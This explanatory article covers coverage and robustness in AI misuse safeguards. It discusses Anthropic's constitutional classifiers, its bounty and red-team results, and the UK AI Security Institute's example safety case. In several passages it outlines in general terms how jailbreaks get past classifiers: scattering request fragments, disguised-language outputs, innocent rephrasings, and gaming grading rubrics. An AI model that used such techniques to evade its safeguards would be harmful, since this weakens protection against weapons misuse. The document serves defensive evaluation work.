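# Coverage and robustness in safeguards against AI misuse

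## What coverage and robustness measure

A misuse safeguard is a technical measure that stops users from getting harmful information or actions out of an AI system. This is close to the definition in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a guide for developers from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI models. A safeguard's coverage is how much of the relevant harmful use it catches when nobody tries to evade it. Its robustness is how well it keeps catching the requests its developer meant it to catch when somebody does try. A safeguard can do well on one and badly on the other, and a single figure for "harmful requests blocked" doesn't show which one is weak.

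Coverage and robustness come up mostly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where developers worry that a capable model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system. The safeguard is usually a safety classifier.

### What a safety classifier does

A safety classifier is an automated system that checks a user's requests and the answers from a separate model, and blocks any it classifies as harmful. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs several classifiers at once, each checking for one type of harm while the main conversation continues.

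*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one such design. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a set threshold. Each classifier also compensates for gaps in the other. For example, the input classifier blocks requests for replies in a private code, which an output classifier could not read. A later version, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. It screens all traffic with a classifier that uses little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more.

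When a safeguard blocks a request, the user often sees a refusal. With Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, a blocked biology request goes to a less capable model instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Refusal training changes the model itself, teaching it to follow principles that forbid certain kinds of help. The same network that could produce an answer therefore also determines whether to produce it, so a prompt that changes how the model interprets the situation can also change whether it refuses. A classifier, by contrast, only labels text, and the developer can retrain it without changing the main model. Most developers that use classifiers also keep refusal training. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses both, along with identity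 checks and account bans.

### The basic terms, with a harmless example

Suppose a school gives its pupils an AI homework assistant and wants to make sure that it never writes their essays for them.

The school needs a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm, by what route, and what help they would need from the model. In this case, the person is a pupil with a deadline, who will hand in text the assistant wrote and needs whole paragraphs of it. Real threat models have the same parts. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) focuses on people with a basic science education who want to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and would need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

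Uplift is the help a model gives beyond what a person could get from other available tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as a marginal increase in a user's ability, so the result depends heavily on the comparison point. If a website already sells finished essays, the homework assistant adds little. Anthropic's 2025 report compares against the tools attackers would have had in 2023. Developers test what an unguarded model can do by using a helpful-only model, a version trained to refuse far less.

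Dual-use knowledge or tasks serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, an explanation of how to build an argument helps an honest student and a cheat equally. In biology the overlap can be nearly complete. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom.

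A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to produce what its safeguards should have blocked. For example, when an assistant refuses to write a pupil's essay, the pupil might get it by asking for a speech in a play instead. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain, as the play trick would be if it worked for nearly every essay topic. Sharma and colleagues care most about universal jailbreaks because a non-expert needs detailed help with nearly every step, and needs the answers to be reliable because they can't check them. A red team is a group of people whom the developer asks to attack the system and find jailbreaks.

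Recall is the share of in-scope items that a classifier flags. If pupils send 100 requests for finished essays and the classifier flags 90, its recall is 90%. A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier blocks or flags, such as a pupil's question about what a semicolon is for.

### Where a harmful request can get lost

To get from a worry about weapons to a working classifier, a developer writes a threat model, decides on a scope, turns the scope into written rules, generates training data from the rules, and sets a threshold for blocking. Each step can cause the classifier to miss some harmful requests.

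Threat modelling narrows a broad risk to specific paths. Clymer and colleagues give the example of going from cyber offence in general to one path, such as writing a computer virus. This makes the work feasible but leaves out other paths. The school, for example, may have thought only of pupils and forgotten the parent who asks for an essay on a child's behalf. In its 2025 report, Anthropic said it had provisionally set aside threats that do not involve weeks of contact with the model, and that its protection was lower against approaches to these weapons other than the ones it had focused on. It thought such threats were less likely but acknowledged that it was unsure.

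The scope is the set of requests and answers that the developer has decided a safeguard should catch. The AI Security Institute suggests deriving it from existing policy, so that a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent such use, ideally with the threat actors named. Dual use makes this difficult. A scope that covered all of virology would block vaccine labs as well as weapon-makers, so developers leave some things out on purpose, and a few of those will be harmful. For example, in a 2026 post on Fable 5's cyber classifiers, Anthropic lists scams without malware as outside their scope, though other classifiers may catch some of what these leave out. Similarly, the school might allow outlines because teachers recommend them, and a pupil could then ask for one so detailed that only the connecting words are missing.

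The rules come next. Sharma and colleagues call theirs a constitution, which lists permitted and restricted categories in ordinary language. For example, explaining high-school chemistry falls in a permitted category and acquiring restricted chemicals in a restricted one. The rules can miss a request that the developer meant to catch, either because no restricted category describes it or because a permitted one seems to. In the school example, a rule against "essays" can miss a pupil's request for a book report.

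The developer then needs examples. Sharma and colleagues had a helpful-only model write requests across all the categories, with harmful and harmless answers to each, and produced more variants by paraphrasing, translating and applying known jailbreak techniques. A classifier can only learn from the examples such a process produces. If all the school's examples concern history and literature, lab reports may get through. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an openly available classifier trained on synthetic data, argues that coverage is limited by how finely the categories are divided, because a generator given a coarse instruction keeps producing a few typical cases. Its training data therefore covers many narrow subcategories. It also includes harmless examples that closely resemble a harmful one in topic and vocabulary, which keeps false positives down.

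Finally, the threshold may be too high. If an essay request scores 0.45 and the assistant blocks at 0.5, the request passes even though every earlier step went right. Blocking at 0.4 would catch it, but would also block more harmless questions about semicolons. Developers who badly want to avoid misses accept these mistakes and deliberately block a band of probably harmless requests as a safety margin.

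Developers repeat these steps after release. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic wanted fewer false positives from Fable 5's biology classifier, so it rewrote the rules with expert advice, used the new rules to make training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the retrained classifier made about 85% fewer biology-related blocks and still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content.

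Some losses are harder to notice than others. If a developer bases its test questions on its own rules, any request that fell outside the threat model or the scope will be missing from the test too. The classifier can then score 100% and still let that request through every time.

### Three meanings of "coverage"

People use the word for at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

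Coverage can mean that a classifier's scope includes the harm it is meant to prevent. Testing the classifier can't show whether it does, so someone who knows the field has to compare the scope with the ways people could actually do damage.

Coverage can mean the classifier's recall on undisguised requests, which is the share of in-scope requests it catches when users ask plainly. A developer can measure this with a good test set.

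Coverage can also mean traffic coverage, the share of conversations on which a safeguard runs. Anthropic's 2025 report mentions several reasons it might fall below 100%: an output classifier can go down, vetted customers can get exemptions, and safeguards can perform differently across products. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends that developers report safeguard adequacy for each major deployment configuration, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

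Coverage, as defined at the beginning, combines scope and recall. Suppose the scope includes 80% of the harmful requests that matter, and the classifier catches 87.5% of those when users ask plainly. Coverage is then 70% (0.8 × 0.875), ignoring any requests outside the scope that the classifier catches by chance. A scope of 70% with perfect recall gives the same coverage, but the developer would then have to widen the scope to improve it, because more training data on the existing rules wouldn't help.

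### An illustration in numbers

The arithmetic below is hypothetical, though its starting values are similar to block rates that Anthropic published in 2025 for somewhat different quantities.

Let c be the share of relevant harmful requests that the classifier blocks when users ask plainly, and let r be the share of those that it still blocks under attack. Some requests get through because the classifier misses them even in plain form, and these make up 1 − c. Others get through because an attack defeats a block that would have worked on the plain version, and these make up c(1 − r). The total is

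(1 − c) + c(1 − r) = 1 − cr.

| c (blocked when asked plainly) | r (of those, still blocked under attack) | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.99 | 30.7% |
| 0.70 | 0.999 | 30.07% |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 30% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 10.9% |

Raising r from 0.99 to 0.999 makes attacks succeed a tenth as often. That is a large achievement for a security team, but it lowers the total leak by less than one percentage point, and even perfect robustness would leave a leak of 30%. Raising c to 0.9 instead removes nearly two thirds of the leak.

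The expression is symmetric in coverage and robustness, so a classifier with c = 0.99 and r = 0.70 also lets 30.7% of harmful requests through, and its developer should work on jailbreaks. Improving the lower number helps most, so the developer has to know both. Traffic coverage is a third factor in the same product. If the classifier runs on only 95% of conversations, and harmful requests are spread evenly across all conversations, the share let through rises from 30.7% to about 34.2%.

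The formula counts a textbook fact and the hardest step of a dangerous process as one request each, although uplift depends far more on the hard step. It also assumes that attackers choose questions at random, when in practice they look for gaps. If a project needs answers to ten questions and each has an independent 30.7% chance of getting through, all ten will get through less than once in 100,000 tries, but if all ten belong to a topic that the scope omits, they will get through every time. The average gives almost no information about which case applies.

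The value of r is also not fixed. It depends on how long people try, so Clymer and colleagues have their red team produce a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. It also depends on the question, since some are easier to jailbreak than others. An attack can also backfire. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) notes that some developers may train a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains, in which case a disguise could get a request blocked that would have passed in plain words.

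### Why the two need separate tests

Maple and colleagues treat baseline safety and jailbreak robustness as related but separate properties of a system. Two systems may respond equally safely to plain prompts but differ greatly in how easily people get past their safeguards, and a system with a worse baseline may lose less under attack. The group's benchmark therefore gives each system the same prompts twice, first plain and then disguised, and reports the drop in the rate of safe responses. In the notation above, that drop is c − cr, or c(1 − r), ignoring attacks that backfire. It doesn't count the harmful prompts that a system answers even when they are plain, 1 − c, so a system can have a drop of zero and still answer a third of the harmful prompts in both rounds.

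Coverage and robustness tests need different sets of questions. A coverage test needs plain questions from across the whole field, including areas the developer did not think of. It also needs harmless questions, because a classifier that blocks everything would have perfect coverage but make the model unusable. A robustness test can start with a few questions that the classifier is known to block and disguise them in different ways. Anthropic did roughly this in 2025, using broad sets of biology questions to test coverage and running 25 questions through many known jailbreak techniques to test robustness. GovAI likewise asks for both performance by category of biological risk, with false-positive rates, and a standard account of how easily people can bypass the safeguards.

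Different people have to write the tests for coverage and for robustness, because a virologist who knows which questions matter for a given route to harm may not be able to jailbreak a model, and a skilled jailbreaker may not be able to tell a dangerous answer from a confident wrong one. In the procedure that Clymer and colleagues propose, threat-model experts write the requests and a red team then tries to get the model to answer them. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks similarly rates each finding on separate axes for hacking expertise and prompting expertise.

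Robustness failures and coverage gaps also need different fixes. For a new jailbreak, the developer can have a model write variations on it and retrain the classifier on the results, without reconsidering what the classifier should block. Fixing a coverage gap may require the developer to decide that the missing requests belong in scope, write rules for them, and accept that some legitimate users will now be blocked.

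A plain harmful question that gets an answer is not a jailbreak, because the user bypassed no safeguard. A bounty that pays for universal jailbreaks, as Anthropic's did in 2025, gives participants little reason to report such an answer. Thousands of hours of red-teaming on ten fixed questions also cannot reveal other harmful questions that the classifier doesn't block.

Some failures are hard to classify as coverage or robustness problems. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and an evaluator could call that either a clever disguise or a gap in the classifier's scope. One way to decide is to request the same content without the cover story. The failure is one of robustness if the classifier blocks the plain request, and one of coverage if it allows that request too.

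## Anthropic's 2025 classifiers for biological and chemical weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers that blocked help with biological weapons. It did so under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments to strengthen safeguards as models gain more dangerous capabilities. The policy's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company didn't know whether Opus 4 was capable enough to need ASL-3 safeguards, but it applied them as a precaution because it couldn't rule that out.

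The policy requires safeguards that are robust to persistent attempts at misuse. In the *Deployment Safeguards Report*, published the same month, Anthropic argued that its classifiers met this standard. The report has separate headings for coverage and robustness, each with its own test questions, so readers can see what evidence supports each.

### How the threat model set the target

The policy does not quantify how robust safeguards must be. Anthropic thought it could not set a precise target because there are no solid real-world statistics on AI-assisted attacks. It therefore interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help someone get a weapon, and to put significant obstacles in those paths. It acknowledged that the standard could be read more strictly, as requiring protection against every path to harm or perfect protection on the chosen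 ones, but rejected both requirements as disproportionate.

Anthropic chose the paths with help from the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and a workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The experts described processes that take a long time, require skill and often fail. Anthropic based its assumption that a novice needs lengthy guidance on these accounts. That assumption shaped the scope of the classifiers and the attacks Anthropic worried about.

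Anthropic says that the ASL-3 safeguards aren't meant to stop someone from getting a single commonly available fact, such as a chemical formula, although they often do. Such a fact adds little to the danger if the danger lies in sustained guidance. To set the scope, Anthropic sorted uses of the model into those that were prohibited, those that could be permissible but were relevant to the threat model, and those that were clearly permissible, and it generated training examples for each group. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic was still considering whether to add other weapons.

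Because of the same assumption, Anthropic concentrated on what it calls "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which work across the domain and leave most of the model's ability intact. It treats both properties as matters of degree.

The narrow scope is also part of Anthropic's argument that the classifiers are robust. Anthropic expects fewer people to look for jailbreaks when the classifiers block only a few applications and users with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption. A wider scope would catch more harmful requests but, by the same reasoning, would also give more ordinary users a motive to break the safeguard.

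Outsiders can't check whether the classifiers' scope fits the threat, because Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models internal to avoid encouraging misuse. The published evidence on coverage instead shows how many questions from particular test sets the classifiers caught.

### The coverage tests

Anthropic ran the classifiers on three sets of biology material and counted an item as blocked if a classifier flagged either the prompt or the model's answer.

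The classifiers blocked 64.6% of the items in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public collection of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They blocked 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of difficult virology questions, some of which depend on images. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives human experts' average score on VCT as 22.1%. The classifiers blocked 100% of the remaining material, which came from an internal uplift trial in which people tried to plan an attack.

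Anthropic didn't expect its classifiers to block every question in WMDP or VCT. Both benchmarks leave out the most dangerous questions in their fields, because publishing them would spread hazardous information. The remaining questions cover knowledge that a weapon-maker would probably need but that many harmless virologists also have. A classifier that blocked all of them would probably block a lot of ordinary virology too.

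This is a good explanation for a score below 100%, but it also makes the score hard to interpret. Suppose a classifier blocks 646 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, for a score of 64.6%. If 650 items are within the classifier's scope and all the blocked items are among them, it catches over 99% of what its developer meant it to block. If 900 items are within scope, it catches at most 72%. To tell these cases apart, a biologist would have to label each item as in or out of scope before the test, and the published report contains no such breakdown.

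The 100% score from the uplift trial is better evidence about the threat that Anthropic had in mind. Participants in such a trial ask whatever they need to know as they work, so their questions resemble a novice's more closely than an exam does. Anthropic usually gives them a model without safeguards, so they also have no reason to disguise their questions. But Anthropic based the trial and the classifiers on similar ideas about how an attack would go. If those ideas leave out a route to a weapon, the trial probably leaves it out too, and the score stays at 100% even if the classifiers miss it. The report also doesn't give the number of prompts, so it's unclear how rare misses would have to be to go unnoticed.

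### The automated robustness tests

To test robustness, Anthropic started with 25 questions that a biology expert wrote to resemble a real attacker's. It disguised them using a variety of known jailbreak techniques, producing about 10,000 prompts. It removed prompts so heavily disguised that even a helpful-only model couldn't answer them, since an attacker would gain nothing from them. For 99.7% of the prompts, the classifiers blocked either the prompt or the answer.

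The remaining 0.3% is about 30 prompts. If they are scattered over many techniques and questions, an attacker would struggle to get a second answer after the first. If most of them come from one technique, that technique could work on all 25 questions, which would make it the universal jailbreak that Anthropic wanted to prevent. The average would be 99.7% in both cases. The test also used only known techniques.

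Anthropic also tested the classifiers on attacks that people had devised during a bounty on an early version, keeping only those that drew an answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The early version blocked 93.1% of these attacks, and the version about to be released blocked 98.3%. The improvement on these old attacks is real, but the comparison favours the newer version because participants had looked for weaknesses in the early one and had no chance to adapt to its successor. Sharma and colleagues give the same caution about a similar comparison in their own paper.

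### How people fared against the classifiers

Only people who are trying to break a system can show how it holds up against attackers who adapt. Sharma and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind on a prototype. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, but none contained answers to all ten. The trade-off for this robustness was a high refusal rate, about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

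The safeguards report gives more space to a later public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even people who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours of active work for the eighth. Those who answered the sixth needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from an automatic grader, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

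These hours cover only the people who succeeded. They are useful for estimating roughly what a skilled attacker would cost, and Anthropic uses them that way. At 50 hours of work, its top bounty of $26,000 comes to $520 an hour. The hours don't show how likely a determined attacker is to succeed, because volunteers give up for many reasons, including boredom.

A person can also get every question answered without a universal jailbreak, by using different tricks on different questions. This may be why Anthropic's later summary, *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, mentions only one universal jailbreak from the bounty on the first-generation system.

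The more important limitation is that none of these people attacked the classifiers that Anthropic deployed with Opus 4. The public challenge tested classifiers for chemical weapons, whereas the deployed ones covered biological weapons. The deployed classifiers were also smaller, and Anthropic tuned them to produce fewer false positives. Either change could make them easier to get past, and Anthropic says there is no guarantee that the deployed system is as robust as the one tested.

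Robustness also varied a lot between questions. In the invited exercise, only four reports contained a successful jailbreak for the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 did for the easiest. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker whose questions happen to be easy to jailbreak would face a weaker safeguard than the results suggest. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing test questions that a malicious person would need answered.

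This variation also weakens one argument that partial jailbreaks matter less than universal ones. Sharma and colleagues model a weapons project as a series of steps. At each step, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and a 40% chance of getting a partial one, figures based on their most successful participant. If a project needs detailed answers at ten steps, the chance of getting them all is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. The model assumes that steps are independent and equally difficult, and Sharma and colleagues present it only as an illustration. If one jailbreak works on several steps, or if the attacker already knows how to do the steps that are hardest to jailbreak, the true chance is much higher.

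### How Anthropic grades a jailbroken answer

An attack has worked only if the answer contains something useful. Anthropic checks this with rubric grading, in which a language model scores answers against a list of expected details.

The procedure is easiest to follow with a harmless question, such as how to bake sourdough bread. The developer has a helpful-only model answer the question several times. A language model then collects the details that keep coming up, such as the oven temperature and the resting time, into a checklist. A grader gives a new answer one point for each item it contains. If the helpful-only model's answers average eight points, a jailbroken answer that scores four has half their detail, which was the usual threshold for a successful attack in these tests.

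In the public challenge, successful jailbreaks usually produced less detailed answers than the helpful-only model did. Anthropic's average scores for the eight questions add up to 38.7 points for jailbroken answers, about 69% of the helpful-only total of 55.95. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, at 4.8 against 4.4. Part of the gap arose because participants moved to the next question as soon as they passed. Anthropic acknowledges this but still takes the scores as a sign that many jailbreaks make the model worse.

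Other tests support that conclusion more directly. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 paper on the later system, reports results for Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but only 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that split up the request and disguised the answer. GPQA questions have four options, so 32.3% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The large difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers can find others that reduce accuracy less, which is bad for the defender.

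Anthropic also tested whether a jailbreak an expert had found would help novices. It divided 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology into three groups of eight and gave them up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, one had a helpful-only model, and one had a safeguarded model plus a tool that applied the jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The helpful-only group did significantly better than the other two, while the jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-only group.

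This trial is the most relevant evidence in the report on whether getting past the classifier is enough to cause harm, but with eight people in a group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Technical problems also disrupted the jailbreak group, which received an extra day to compensate. Anthropic cautions against assuming that the result holds for other jailbreaks.

The rubric is built from a model's answers, so it gives credit for details the model usually includes, whether or not they are correct. Participants in the invited exercise also learned to exploit it. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mostly rephrased the question until it looked innocent or asked for very long answers, which scored points by volume. When they gave a random sample of the exercise's prompts to a helpful-only model, only about 16% of the attacks succeeded,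 probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions so much. Some of the recorded successes were therefore less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. An innocent rephrasing that does bring out the dangerous content is more serious, and could as easily reflect a gap in coverage as a lack of robustness.

### Repairing the classifiers after a jailbreak

Anthropic's case also depends on fixing new jailbreaks quickly, because it didn't claim that nobody would find any. The fix is to retrain on variations of known attacks, a method Anthropic calls rapid response. The safeguards report describes an experiment with this method.

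Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the invited red-teaming exercise and split them in half by date. It generated variations on attacks from the earlier half, trained a classifier on those, and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, though putting it into service could take days.

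Splitting the prompts by date was sensible, since a developer can only train on attacks that have already happened. But both halves came from the same exercise, in which the same people worked on the same ten questions, so the later attacks probably had a lot in common with the earlier ones. Anthropic expects some future attacks to get around this sort of repair altogether and require different defences.

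The repair also raised the false positive rate on the biology questions in GPQA, which are harmless, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks the retrained classifier had begun to block more questions about general biology, and that more harmless training examples would correct this. Anthropic had meant only to improve robustness, but the retraining also changed how the classifier handled plain questions, so each repair needs a fresh test on both harmless and harmful plain questions.

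Based on this experiment and the red-teaming, Anthropic predicted in May 2025 that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. As of its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak since the launch. It had learned of others privately, through the bounty and outside red teams, and had fixed all but the most recent. The fixes had taken longer than it hoped.

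The absence of public jailbreaks is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how well Anthropic can find jailbreaks. It pays outside firms to search for them on hidden forums and markets, and it admits that the firms may find none only because they didn't get into the right places. By early 2026 it had also given less priority to checking conversations after the fact, which it had earlier described as a way to spot jailbreaks in use.

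### What eight fixed questions can test

Anthropic admits doubts about attackers who need only a little guidance or who take a route it didn't study. A person might get a good plan from the model in one sitting and carry it out alone over the following months. Anthropic expects that someone with months to spend would return for advice, and its classifiers try to block short exchanges too. But a jailbreak that works for one afternoon before Anthropic fixes it would be enough for someone who needs only one sitting.

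The bounty can do little to resolve these doubts. According to the 2026 Risk Report, approved participants get free access to a test version of the model and may use it only on eight harmful biology questions that Anthropic supplies. Anthropic chose questions that the classifiers would block when asked plainly. It pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and an average of more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025.

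This is a good test of robustness because every participant gets the same questions, each question has its own rubric, and a participant who gets an answer must have got past a block. It also means Anthropic doesn't have to ask members of the public to write their own questions about biological weapons.

But the design doesn't test coverage. All eight questions are ones that the classifier already blocks, so in the formula 1 − cr, c is 1 for those questions, and participants try to lower r. If the classifier's scope omitted an important step in making a weapon, none of the eight questions would concern that step, because the classifier wouldn't block a plain question about it. Looking for that gap would be outside the rules of the programme.

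Anthropic relies on consultation with domain experts and internal evaluations for coverage. The 2026 Risk Report describes its refusal rules as quite broad on the relevant topics but gives no new figures like the 64.6% and 72.3% from 2025. Before deploying a significantly changed version of the classifiers, Anthropic runs a dedicated bounty on it, so outsiders can regularly test robustness. The report describes no similar outside check on coverage.

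While the public challenge was still running, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, raised a different objection to the bounty. He was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's bounties do pay something for partial success, and its threat model assumes an attacker who needs dozens of answers and gains little from a few. That assumption is a weaker reply to Willison if the attacker needs help with only one or two hard steps.

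### What the later versions changed

Further red-teaming exposed two general weaknesses in the first generation. Attackers could get past the input classifier by scattering the pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text and having the model put them together. They could also get past a classifier that checked only the output by having the model answer in disguised language that looked harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the changes Anthropic made in response, most of which concern robustness and cost.

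The exchange classifier, which checks both sides of the conversation, made disguised answers easier to recognise but used 50% more computing power than the older pair of classifiers. Anthropic then put a classifier that uses less computing power in front of it as a first check. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because the first classifier doesn't refuse anything itself.

In the final version, a linear probe does this first check. It takes numbers the main model has already computed while reading and writing, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds them up to give a score. This needs almost no extra computing power, but training the probe is awkward because each training label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. Training the probe to label every word of such an exchange as harmful would teach it to give harmless openings high scores.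 Anthropic's researchers therefore averaged the score over 16 tokens and weighted the error at each position in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged score. Positions with low scores then count for very little, while high scores in a harmless exchange are penalized heavily.

When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The combination works better than either part alone, partly because the two tend to make different mistakes. On traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. Anthropic estimates that the whole system uses roughly 1% of the computing power needed to run the main model, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

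The table shows the results for each version. The paper counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the guarded model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Version | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
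| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version clearly needs less computation, but the evidence that it is more robust is weaker than the vulnerability rates suggest. If it had been as easy to break as the first version, about four high-risk vulnerabilities would be expected in 198,000 attempts. One or none would still turn up by chance more than one time in ten, assuming that people find vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate. Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two versions. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old ones for practice, raised the reward for universal jailbreaks, and cut the reward for attacks that answered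 fewer questions. New questions help detect a classifier that has only become good at blocking the old ones, but they make the versions harder to compare.

Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in the original system's paper. The drop is only about a third when measured against the first-generation system in the table, and both intermediate versions refused less. A lower refusal rate can mean that a classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it now blocks a narrower range of topics. Only a test on plain harmful questions from across the field could show which explanation is right, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports no such test.

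According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic rolled out the upgraded system in early 2026. In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming on the final version, nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Bounty participants had also found no such attack on the preceding version, which ran two classifiers in sequence. However, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that earlier version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

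## The UK AI Security Institute's example safety case

Anthropic's 2025 report contained block rates and hours of red-teaming, but it didn't turn them into an estimate of how much risk remained. Readers couldn't tell, for example, whether it was enough that a universal jailbreak took about 50 hours. In May 2025 the AI Security Institute published a method for answering that question in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, written with researchers from Redwood Research (a non-profit that studies AI safety), the research programme MATS, and MIT. According to the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the aim was to let developers set thresholds for safeguards and base release decisions on them.

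In a safety case, a developer makes a structured argument from evidence that its system is safe enough for a particular use. The method comes from older safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reproduces a definition that mentions six of them in the UK. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as that an AI assistant won't raise the risk of a large-scale attack above a set level. The developer then divides this claim into narrower ones until a test or an expert's judgement can support each.

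Early safety cases for AI could argue that a model wasn't capable enough to cause the harm in question, as *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) does. That argument fails once tests show that the model could help an attacker. Clymer and colleagues assume that this has already happened, so their hypothetical developer has to show that its safeguards keep the risk low.

### The five principles

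The safety case builds on the institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025. The principles are five steps for a developer to follow.

| Step | What the developer does | What it mostly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the requirements | Says what the safeguards must prevent, by which threat actors, and on what assumptions | Scope |
| 2. Make a safeguards plan | Lists the measures that block harmful behaviour, keep attackers out, and keep the other measures effective over time | Design |
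| 3. Document the evidence | Collects red-teaming results, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks, with help from third parties | Robustness, and some recall on plain requests |
| 4. Plan regular assessment | Repeats the tests as new jailbreaks appear | Robustness |
| 5. Decide whether this is enough | Writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to, and shares it for criticism | Both, given the requirements from step 1 |

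Developers define what a safeguard should catch only in the first step. In the fifth, they compare the safeguards with those requirements, so a developer whose requirements are too narrow can complete all five steps and still leave a dangerous topic unprotected. The AI Security Institute recommends involving outside reviewers in the third and fifth steps. They might notice the gap, but only if they question the requirements as well as the test results.

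### What the developer has to prove

The top claim in the example is that the assistant adds no more than a threshold amount of expected harm, T, which a developer could measure in deaths per year or in financial damage. Three claims support the top claim: the assistant can raise the risk above T through only one pathway, the safeguards keep the risk from that pathway below T, and the safeguards will stay in place.

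The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Only a project of more than two weeks counts as an attempt. These definitions make the problem manageable, but the claim that the assistant can help along only one pathway depends on coverage. The evidence for this claim is expert assessment of tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. If the assistant can also help along a second pathway, the red-teaming in the rest of the case won't reveal it.

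### From red-teaming to a curve

Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers every stage of the pathway, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would use.

The red team tries to get the requests answered. It includes contractors with a record of getting past safeguards and members of the public who take part in a bounty. The contractors earn a wage plus a bonus for results, and they hold no shares in the developer, because a shareholder would gain from a release and might not try as hard. Red-teamers may use anything a novice could use, including other AI models, a cash budget and jailbreaks sold on black markets.

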